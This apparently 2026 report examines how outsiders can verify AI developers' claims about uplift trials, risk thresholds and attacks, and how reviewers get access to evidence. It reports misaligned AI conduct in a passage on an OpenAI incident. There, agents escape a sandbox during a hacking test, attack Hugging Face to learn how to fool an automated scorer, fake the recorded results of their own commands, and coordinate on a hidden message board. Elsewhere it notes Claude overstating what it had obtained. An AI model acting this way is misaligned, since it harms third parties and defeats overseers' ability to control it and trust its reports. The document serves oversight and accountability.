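STREAM, the reporting standard for benchmarks, does not cover trials with people. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) try to fill this gap in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, which gives 33 guidelines based on five principles. They took four of the principles from a standard work on social science experiments and added one on transparency. The last column shows how the principles apply to the trial with 153 novices.

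| Principle | Question | Hong and colleagues' trial |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the outcome reflect the ability that matters? | Real laboratory work, but as separate and partly simplified tasks |
| Internal validity | Did access to AI cause the difference? | Random groups and assessors who didn't know who had AI, but new models arrived midway |
| External validity | To whom and to what does the result apply? | Novices in an equipped laboratory, with no need for secrecy |
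| Statistical conclusion validity | Is the evidence strong enough for the claim? | Too few completions for the main question |
| Transparency, repeatability and verification | Can others examine and repeat the work? | Public plan and analysis code, but a repeat would need the same old models |

In their guidelines, Kelly and colleagues want researchers who claim a new effect of AI to use a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, since early mistakes could mislead a young field. By that standard, the cell culture result is only suggestive. Detecting a doubling in the core sequence would also require about 480 people per group instead of about 250. With groups that large, a trial that takes eight weeks of laboratory time may not be run at all.

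They also recommend fixing the model version for the whole trial. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants new models as they came out, including GPT-5 for the last two weeks. This makes the result harder to attribute to any one model, but it is closer to how people use AI, and a trial with fixed models is even more out of date when it ends.

Another guideline asks researchers to flag support from companies whose products they test. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that approved publication. Hong and colleagues disclose this and say funders had no authority over the design. Kelly and colleagues concede their framework is untested, so nobody yet knows whether trials that follow it give more reliable results.

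### Have there been trials with 2026 models?

At least one written trial has tested such claims. *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that participants in a virology exercise scored 0.27 on average in the control group and up to 0.68 with the model, about 2.5 times as much. Plans written with Mythos Preview still contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6, so a plan can score much better and still be unlikely to work.

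*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that only Anthropic runs expert uplift trials of this type, and that others can't replicate them. In Anthropic's earlier trials, uplift rose from 1.82 with Opus 4 to 1.97 with Opus 4.5, just below a threshold of 2 the company had set in advance. The difference between 1.97 and 2 would be undetectable with groups as small as the 8 to 10 people in the trial on acquiring weapons. Measured uplift also depends on the exercise, since *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists 2.53 for Opus 4 in a different trial.

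There seems to be no public randomised laboratory trial of novices using a 2026 model. Until one is published, anyone assessing current models has to combine written tests of new models with laboratory results from older ones.

### Anthropic's judgement on Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic made such a judgement in September 2026, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. Its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, for help with making known weapons, and CB-2, for help with making novel ones. In the system card, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

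Anthropic can treat a model as having CB-1 capabilities as a precaution, without proving that anyone could make a weapon with its help. If it is wrong, the main consequence is unnecessary safeguards. It needs more evidence to conclude that a model lacks CB-2 capabilities, because an error there could leave a dangerous model with too little protection.

The public argument for that half rests on a comparison between Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In the card's summary, Anthropic says that the two differed only modestly across its tests and that Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. It says these weaknesses limit the model's ability to replace scarce human experts, but doesn't name them in the summary. The comparison is reasonable if Anthropic was right about Mythos 5.1, but any mistake about that model would carry over to Opus 5.5.

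In its June system card, Anthropic said its CB-2 decision on Mythos 5 was "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" (copied in *claude fable 5*). It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In August, Anthropic changed its definition of the threshold for novel weapons (*Risk Report*, 2026), so "below CB-2" may mean something different in September than it did in June.

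One of the few public figures relevant to novel weapons comes from a test of biological modelling. Mythos Preview did better than the 75th percentile of human specialists but didn't consistently match the 90th. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* quotes Anthropic's description of this skill as "necessary but not sufficient" for CB-2. If that is right, a model that clearly fails the test lacks CB-2 capabilities, but one that does well may or may not have them. Mythos Preview did too well for the result to be much evidence that it lacks CB-2 capabilities, so that conclusion has to rest on its other weaknesses.

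The system card's summary and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) both mention outside evaluation, but neither publicly confirms the CB-2 judgement. The external testing that the summary says agreed with Anthropic was about automating AI research. METR (2026) did that testing with ten business days of access to Opus 5.5, and didn't set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* names Frontier Design as an outside evaluator without saying what it tested.

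The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, raised a related doubt about the previous Opus model. Opus 5 looked marginally better than Mythos 5 at virology, but Anthropic gave it weaker biological safeguards than Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic explained that Opus 5 wasted effort checking its own work and made tasks more complicated than necessary. The company placed both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 above CB-1 and below CB-2, but gave Opus 5.5 the stronger safeguards, which reduces the danger if it has misjudged that model. However, a skilled user might correct over-checking and over-complication with better instructions. Before relying on such weaknesses to rule out CB-2, readers would want to know how hard Anthropic's testers had tried to correct them.

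## How are claims about attacks that have already happened checked?

Trials on biological weapons have to use harmless substitutes, but some claims about computer attacks concern real attacks, which usually leave traces on the victim's machines. In November 2025 Anthropic claimed that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude models against about 30 organisations, with the AI doing 80–90% of the work. In July 2026 OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outsiders could check much more about the Hugging Face break-in than about the attacks Anthropic described.

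### What investigators look for

Indicators of compromise are technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers and the fingerprints of their files. An organisation that finds the same traces in its own records can infer that the same attackers hit it too, as the security researcher Toby Murray explains in The Conversation (Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*). Each match is also an independent check on the original report. Murray gives as a good example an advisory on Chinese espionage, with detailed indicators, that CISA published with agencies from other countries.

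Victims can confirm that a break-in happened and what the attackers took, although many prefer to keep quiet. Governments can add what they know from intelligence, usually without showing the evidence. Security firms can examine the victim's machines or search their other customers' records for traces of the same attack.

When AI is involved, a report usually makes several assertions at once, and each needs different evidence.

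| Assertion | Evidence that would support it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| An attack occurred | Records of the intrusion, stolen data, matching indicators elsewhere | Victims and forensic firms |
| The attackers used AI | Logs of their requests to a model | The model's developer, or the attackers if they ran it themselves |
| AI did most of the work | Logs of what both the AI and the people did, and a stated way of counting | The attackers; the developer sees part of it |
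| A named state was responsible | Servers, tools and targets shared with known operations, or intelligence | Governments and security firms |

Indicators can match perfectly without revealing whether a person or a model composed the commands.

### The paper that blamed AI for 80% of ransomware

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues from the MIT Sloan School of Management and the security vendor Safe Security published *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper that examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024. The paper attributed 2,272 of the attacks (80.83%) to "AI-enabled" groups, and its summary turned this into the claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks.

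Siegel and colleagues counted every recorded attack by any group they labelled AI-enabled, whether or not AI played a part in it. By this method, if a gang once asked a chatbot to translate an email, all its attacks would count as AI-driven. The flaw is visible in the paper's own table, where the totals for eight groups, from LockBit with 815 attacks down to Funksec with 74, add up to exactly 2,272.

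The labels were also poorly supported. The table cites CISA advisories for four of the groups, which account for 1,707 attacks, but Gooding (2025) notes that none of the advisories cited in the paper mentions AI. For Akira, with another 314 attacks, the table cites a web page whose title describes the group as poised to launch AI-driven attacks in 2025, after the period studied. Without those five groups, the share falls from 81% to 9%.

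The figure spread before anyone challenged it publicly. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that AI had powered these attacks and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". An MIT Sloan blog post also put the figure in its title. In late October, Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who monitors many of the groups, criticized the paper because it claimed without evidence that almost every major group used AI, as quoted in *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*. The paper also treated Emotet, malware that had been defunct for years, as AI-driven. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reports that MIT Sloan then withdrew the paper, and Techzine reports that the school gave the blog post a more neutral title.

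Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes Beaumont's own claim that ransomware using generative AI "is not a thing". His reason is that the firms that respond to attacks mostly trace them to stolen passwords and unpatched devices. That is good evidence about how attackers get in, but much weaker evidence about whether they used a chatbot to write their emails or sort what they stole. The withdrawal removed the support for the 80% figure but didn't show what the true share was.

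### What did Anthropic claim about GTG-1002?

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind the November 2025 case. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the company detected the operation in mid-September, investigated it for ten days, banned the accounts and notified the authorities. The attackers chose the targets and approved the major steps, and they used Claude Code, a tool for programmers, to look for weaknesses, break in and sort through stolen data.

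Anthropic counted roughly 30 targets but confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. Some coverage confused the two. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* said Anthropic had claimed breaches at 30 or more organisations.

The 80–90% figure came from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. At its peak, the operation sent Claude several requests per second, faster than anyone could type them. This is good evidence that software was feeding Claude its tasks, but it is less clear what the percentage measures. In Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude ran for one to six hours and people spent two to 20 minutes reviewing the results. People therefore contributed at most about 14% of the time in either example.

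That leaves out the people who built the software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building it was the hardest part of the system and took intensive human work. As an invented example, suppose the attackers spent 200 hours building it and used it on 30 targets, with Claude working for four hours on each target and a person for ten minutes. Claude's share of the time would be 96% without the building work and 37% with it. Anthropic's figure refers to "tactical" work, which presumably excludes the preparation. The word "tactical" is missing from Ars Technica's headline, *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

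Anthropic also saw only what passed through Claude. If the attackers did some of the work by hand or with another company's model, Anthropic's logs wouldn't show it. The estimate could then be too high even if Anthropic counted everything in its logs correctly.

### Were the critics right?

Beaumont objected mainly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. He added that the attackers used off-the-shelf tools that could already be detected, so the report gave defenders nothing to act on. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) says that the site's requests for technical information went unanswered, and quotes another researcher, Daniel Card, calling the report "marketing guff".

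Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. This may have helped those organisations, but the public didn't learn who they were or whether the indicators matched anything in their records. Publishing indicators can alert attackers, who then switch servers, although Klein said only that Anthropic hadn't wanted to share them with the general public. Anthropic could at least have published a hash of the list, as it later did for software flaws.

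Public indicators would have helped outsiders confirm the attack and perhaps connect it to a known group. They would have revealed almost nothing about the claim that made the report famous, which was how much of the work Claude did. According to CyberScoop, Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked for more useful evidence on that point: prompts, code samples, failures and how often people had to step in.

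Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asked Ars Technica why the models gave these attackers what they wanted 90% of the time when everyone else got flattery, refusals and nonsense. But the 80–90% figure measured how much of the work Claude did, not how often it succeeded. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and claimed to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Claude may well have done most of the work and done a lot of it badly, which would also fit the small number of successful intrusions.

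Anthropic's account was plausible even in 2025. Murray noted that many steps in a break-in resemble the programming tasks people already used Claude Code for. Researchers at New York University had also automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT. Later models have made the account easier to believe, but their abilities are weak evidence of what an older model did in September 2025.

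The best evidence is still in Anthropic's logs. A victim can see commands arriving from the attackers' servers but usually can't tell whether a model wrote them. The developer is therefore the most important witness, but the story also made its product look powerful. An outside investigator with access to the logs could have checked the 80–90% figure without publishing anything that would help attackers.

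### Was it China?

Klein gave CyberScoop several reasons for blaming China. The group's servers and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose.

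Working hours are easy to fake and, on their own, fit many people. The overlap in servers would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders could not examine it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could build their own, and suggested that they wanted to be seen. That might explain the choice, but it is speculation, and somebody posing as a Chinese group might also want attention.

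The claim then appeared in ATT&CK, a standard reference catalogue of how known attackers operate, published by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques and attributes the campaign to an actor with a "likely China nexus", which is more cautious than Anthropic's "state-sponsored". Each technique has the same citation, which the data file, MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, identifies as Anthropic's November report.

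The entry shows that MITRE thought the report detailed enough to catalogue, and it gives defenders a common vocabulary for the case. It doesn't repeat the 80–90% figure. MITRE took the techniques from Anthropic's report and did not carry out a second investigation, so citing the entry alongside the report adds no independent evidence for them.

### Did Anthropic publish more in 2026?

Anthropic's next big misuse report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), has more technical detail, but it doesn't cover GTG-1002 because it is limited to operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its overview says that other attackers have since copied the methods used in the November case. It also calls that campaign "suspected state-sponsored", a weaker description than the original report's.

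The most useful comparison is with GTG-20006, a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations. The account has a section headed "Indicators of compromise", names seven pieces of malware and says that Microsoft had described part of the same operation in July. Anthropic's attribution is also consistent with public reporting that links the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian group.

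Outsiders can therefore check claims about the attack itself against a separate source, and they have some basis for judging whether Russia was responsible. Even with better indicators, the claim about Claude's part in the attack would still depend on Anthropic's logs.

### An attack that both sides investigated

In the Hugging Face case, the victim was the first to disclose the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and several credentials. The company had brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement. It was confident that an AI agent system had run the attack from end to end, but didn't know which model it was or who was behind it. Like Anthropic, Hugging Face had inferred the AI's role partly from the huge number of rapid, automated actions, and this inference turned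 out to be right.

OpenAI supplied the missing part of the account. Its technical report says that an alert on 19 July led its staff to credentials for Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts from OpenAI's conference talk that when the staff asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials, they learned that it had already done so. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly accepted responsibility. Its models had escaped from an isolated environment while taking *ExploitGym*, the hacking test on which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had been compared.

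This is much stronger evidence of responsibility than Anthropic had offered against China, because OpenAI had little reason to confess falsely to attacking another company and both companies held records of the same events. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's main systems to 11–13 July. METR later investigated and also found that the attack began on the 11th and that the agents lost access on the 13th.

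Hugging Face published code and evidence from its systems in late July. Elastic, a security company, used this material to match each stage of the attack to detection rules, which nobody could have done from the GTG-1002 report. Elastic already had rules for that kind of behaviour, which supports Beaumont's broader point that an attack run by AI may look familiar to defenders.

OpenAI's 37-page report was less technical. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that it contained no code and left out the instructions given to the agents. But OpenAI did admit to mistakes, which were the main focus of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to an *ExploitGym* run, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need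 to be stopped. In early July OpenAI found that agents had taken over an internal system. It made repairs and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, a day before the relevant escape began.

### What could METR and Redwood see?

OpenAI also let in outsiders. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their access in unusual detail:

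- They received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' runs, including the written reasoning that the models produced before acting.
- They had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for each other on an improvised message board.
- They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and could ask for more data.
- They couldn't run the internal model that did most of the attacking, because OpenAI had deactivated it, and couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.
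- OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. They could say whether it had removed anything important.

They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Hugging Face's records alone couldn't have shown this. The transcripts also showed, much more clearly than in the GTG-1002 case, that agents planned and coordinated the attack, although people had set up the test. The test's instructions limited agents to the specified flaw, and the agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task.

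The investigators also corrected the first explanation of the motive. In July OpenAI said that its models had broken in to get the test's solutions, and Fortune (2026) reported the same. METR found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers before the attack. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answers, and they mostly wanted to learn how to fool it. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that some did want solutions to particular tasks. OpenAI had all the data and still got the main motive wrong at first, which is a good argument for letting people outside the company read the transcripts.

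### What the investigators could not establish

The evidence may have been incomplete or altered. Agents faked the recorded results of some of their own commands in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The fakes METR found were small and obvious, but better ones would have been harder to notice. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained control of the system that held it. METR thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages but couldn't rule it out.

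To see how much was missing, METR traced 100 randomly chosen messages to the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 is too small to give a precise figure, since the true share could be about 96% even if all 100 messages came from those agents. Most transcripts also lacked small parts of the agent's activity.

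A bigger weakness was that the three investigators had six days and more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many to read themselves. They left much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The copies made mistakes, and METR thought they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. METR noticed no deliberate deception but wasn't confident it would have caught any. The investigators checked excerpts by hand but still misunderstood some things. Until their third visit, for example, they thought the name of a leading agent referred to a phase of a project.

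Much of OpenAI's account lay outside METR's investigation. METR didn't see the company's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it. Information about the missed warnings, the quality of the safeguards and the full extent of the break-in therefore comes mainly from OpenAI and Hugging Face. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. It also says that its agents used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, but METR's remit didn't cover attacks on anyone except Hugging Face. Agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the end of the period METR investigated.

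METR also could not explain how training had produced agents that would do this. OpenAI kept the question out of scope and removed some details of how it had trained and used the internal model. The investigators admitted that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had asked in July for a wider role for independent researchers, who would lead or review such investigations, run the models involved and analyse their training data.

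## Who can check evidence that is too dangerous or too confidential to publish?

Controlled access means showing confidential evidence or models to selected reviewers instead of the public. OpenAI used it when it let three outsiders read its agents' transcripts after the Hugging Face attack. Everyone else has to rely on the reviewers, so it matters what they see, who chooses them and whether they can publish unfavorable findings.

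Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything behind the company's safety decisions. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some of it, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Secrecy about training mostly protects the company rather than the public, and a reviewer may need the same details to judge a model's risks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites a person familiar with past dealings with the labs, who said this overlap leads to arguments and redactions.

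### Five degrees of access

| Access | What it can reveal | Who controls scope, time and publication |
|---|---|---|
| A third party's statement in a system card | That an outsider looked at the model, and broadly what they concluded | Mostly the developer, which also publishes the card |
| Testing through an interface | How one version of the model responds to the testers' own tasks | The developer sets the version, dates and limits; the testers choose the tasks |
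| Review of an unredacted risk report | Gaps in the argument, misreported evidence, unjustified redactions | The developer writes the argument and selects the evidence; it may also have to approve publication |
| Inspection of internal records | Incidents, gaps in monitoring, behaviour before release | The two sides negotiate the scope; the developer decides which confidential details may appear |
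| Evaluators working inside the company | Problems that arise during training, or that nobody thought to put in a report | A contract sets the limits; evaluators may be able to publish without approval |

Testing a model through an interface is the usual way to check a capability claim, but it often starts too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Testing that checkpoint can't show what earlier versions did inside the company, whether the company's monitors cover all its uses of a model, or how staff respond to a warning. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an internal model, so a test of a finished product would have missed them. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to be an embedded evaluator, but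 the Hugging Face attack supports it.

In early 2026, METR inspected internal records at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave it more direct access to confidential information and more editorial independence than in earlier projects. Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's announcement, says that METR could test internal models and read the reasoning they wrote before answering. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved which confidential evidence could appear in public. A company could therefore keep embarrassing evidence out of the public version, even if METR took it into account.

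### What METR found in Anthropic's risk report

The best-documented case of an outside review is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and any weaker Anthropic model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had already reached the ceiling of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it met this threshold.

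METR received the survey questions, a description of how Anthropic had followed up on the answers, an internal review of the report and some results of monitoring for faster AI research. It disputed several things:

- The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 49% chance would have given the same answer.
- Five of the 16 had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, which could have pushed the results towards lower risk.
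- One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted that person as a no.
- The survey told employees that it was a main input for deciding whether the model had reached a danger level. It also asked which abilities "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low estimates.
- AI could speed up research dramatically without automating all of it, for example by running every experiment while people chose the direction. Anthropic's argument didn't cover this.

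A careful reader could have spotted some of this without special access. Anthropic's system card disclosed the five higher answers, and anyone could question the argument about full automation. But the answer options, the wording of the survey and the missing response came from material Anthropic shared only with METR.

Even METR had missed the last of these a few weeks earlier. In its March *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that all five employees had changed their answers to negative ones. It learned otherwise only when it examined the survey more closely for the later review.

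METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. In the summary it posted on 8 May, METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. Its own tests of Opus 4.6 persuaded it, as did months of use without any public report of the model automating a key field of research. A company can't offer that kind of public record for a model it hasn't released. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover.

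The March review concerned a different question, whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer or others. METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR would have released part of one passage, but thought that publishing the rest would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk.

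METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions, and the answers provided some of the most useful information. For example, Anthropic had reported how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a hidden harmful task while doing ordinary work. It told METR privately that these experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected problems. Anthropic also revised its draft report in response to the review, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

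Anthropic had the right to remove sensitive information from both reviews and to veto either one. It removed nothing from the review about automated research, and METR reworded one minor point about training in the sabotage review. Readers would normally have no way of knowing that a review had been vetoed, but Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the reports, so outsiders could have noticed if a review had never appeared.

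Not every risk report gets such a review. Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have requested an outside review of the company's August report but had not. By October, SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons.

### A rule for hidden evidence

Anthropic and METR negotiated their own terms, but in May 2026 Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed a standing rule for papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Authors would list every claim they make about the safety of a highly capable model. For each claim, they would state which version they tested and under what conditions, and choose one of three levels of disclosure, with less disclosure allowing only more limited conclusions.

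| Disclosure | When authors may use it | What reviewers or readers get | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication wouldn't materially increase the danger | Test questions, code, scoring rules and the exact checkpoint | An ordinary scientific claim |
| Controlled | Publication would be dangerous, but confidential review is possible | Everything for a confidential panel; a summary and the reasons for secrecy for the public | A strong claim with stated qualifications |
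| Restricted | Even confidential review is impossible | The claim and the reasons for withholding the evidence | Background only, never a conclusion that a model is below a threshold or safe to release |

Suppose the developer of Heron 2, the invented model from the discussion of evaluation reports, submits a paper claiming that the model is too weak at hacking to be dangerous to release. The evidence given is that the model failed in all 50 attempts to take over a simulated company network.

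If the network contains nothing sensitive, the developer should publish it with the scaffold, instructions and logs. Anyone with access to the same checkpoint could then repeat the test.

If the network copies a real bank's defences, a panel of five to seven people would examine the material in a secure environment. The panel would publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim, with any caveats. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let a single expert review material that is confidential but harmless, but they would not allow this for a test of autonomous hacking.

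If the test used unpatched flaws that the developer can't show even to a panel, the 50 failures could appear in the paper as background, but not as evidence that Heron 2 is safe to release.

The claim would be fairly weak even with full publication, since 50 failures are compatible with a success rate of almost 6%. Disclosure lets other people notice this weakness but doesn't fix it. Vishwarupe and colleagues' own invented example, a claim about chemical and biological weapons, has a similar problem. Its panel calls that claim adequately supported within its stated scope, although the testers hadn't given the model a scaffold or checked whether it recognised the test. The panel lists both omissions as caveats, but people who quote its verdict may well leave them out.

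Lee and Brumley already used something like controlled review in their study of browser exploits, since readers had to rely on their own check of the Mythos Preview transcripts. Under the proposal, people with no stake in the paper would do the checking.

### Would the panel work?

Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that reviewing five papers would take the panel 200 to 300 hours in total. That is 40 to 60 hours per paper, or roughly six to twelve per member, which seems optimistic for a difficult hacking claim. METR took over seven weeks to review one section of Anthropic's risk report after receiving the confidential material, though its staff presumably did other work as well. The pilot would accept at most five papers a year, so most claims would have to wait or go unreviewed.

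Leaks are another risk, which the proposal would reduce through secure facilities, a ban on local copies and logs of who opened what. Government AI institutes and other organisations used to sensitive material would host the reviews, so the conference would not have to build its own facilities. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that medical ethics boards and security coordinators already handle dangerous or private information in this way. Even with these measures, a leaked attack method would remain usable long after anyone had traced the leak.

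The panel also needs members who know the field but don't depend on the companies in it, and there aren't many. Members would have to step aside if they had written a paper with the authors in the past five years, received funding from the authors' organisation in the past two, owned shares in it, or had a close relative working there. Evaluation organisations could provide members only if no single developer supplied most of their funding. These rules address financial ties better than they address friendships or hopes of a future job.

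A panel drawn from established academics and government institutes would leave out many independent researchers, including some of the people most likely to find a mistake. Vishwarupe and colleagues don't include this among the objections they answer. The invented example mentions a procedure for qualified researchers to request the test questions, but not who would qualify. Publishing the panel's main doubts would at least give everyone else something to examine.

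The proposal acknowledges that companies might avoid the conference. It argues that they value the legitimacy peer review gives them, and that readers can learn something about a claim from a company's refusal of even confidential review. These incentives may work for research papers. But Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on its own website, where a conference's rules don't apply, and companies also publish system cards themselves.

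### Four levels of assurance

The tiers set what authors must disclose. *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors, instead grades how much confidence an outside audit deserves. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- **AAL-1** roughly matches the best practice of early 2026. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. Brundage's group recommends this as the minimum for developers of the most capable models.
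- **AAL-2** requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company, including its safety decisions and its own use of its models. The group recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading companies.
- **AAL-3** would have auditors take still less on trust. It isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. This isn't feasible yet either.

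METR's review of the risk report probably belongs near AAL-1, because METR saw only summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees and had little way to check them. Evaluators inside the company could get closer to AAL-2 by looking at original records. But even they couldn't rule out hidden or altered records, so a company determined to deceive them might succeed.

*Frontier AI Auditing* also argues that audit conclusions, like absence claims, need to expire, because a new model or a change in safeguards could make them misleading within days or weeks.

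### What a cryptographic proof can show

Technology can replace some of this trust. A developer could publish a hash commitment to a model and run the test on secure hardware. This is a chip that isolates a program from the rest of the computer and signs a record of what it ran. Outsiders could then confirm that the stated test produced the stated score on the committed model, without seeing the model or the questions, but they would still have to trust the chip's maker. A zero-knowledge proof removes that need. It proves mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its inputs, but it takes far more computing power than running the model normally.

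Either method would stop a developer from inventing Heron 2's score of 54% or secretly testing a weaker model, but neither would show that the test was good. Even a perfect proof of the score wouldn't reveal how many questions Heron 2 had refused or whether a better scaffold would have raised the score. A proof therefore supports a claim that a model succeeded much better than a claim that it can't.

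### What does the law require?

As of December 2026, the law requires more testing and reporting than outside verification. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. The usual threshold for systemic risk is 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations in training. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Companies that sign it commit to independent outside evaluations of these models, with exceptions, such as when they can't find a qualified evaluator. Companies that don't sign must meet the Act's requirements another way.

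California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new model, summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must also say to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but as passed in 2025, the law doesn't require them to hire any. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits starting in 2028.

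ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, describing the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to produce records, which a private evaluator can't do. But lawsuits are slow and usually follow the harm, and the court may keep the most sensitive evidence sealed.

American AI companies can still choose whether to give evaluators inside access. The White House accord that AI companies signed in September encourages them to work with an independent auditor or evaluator but does not require it.

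### What happened to the September pledges

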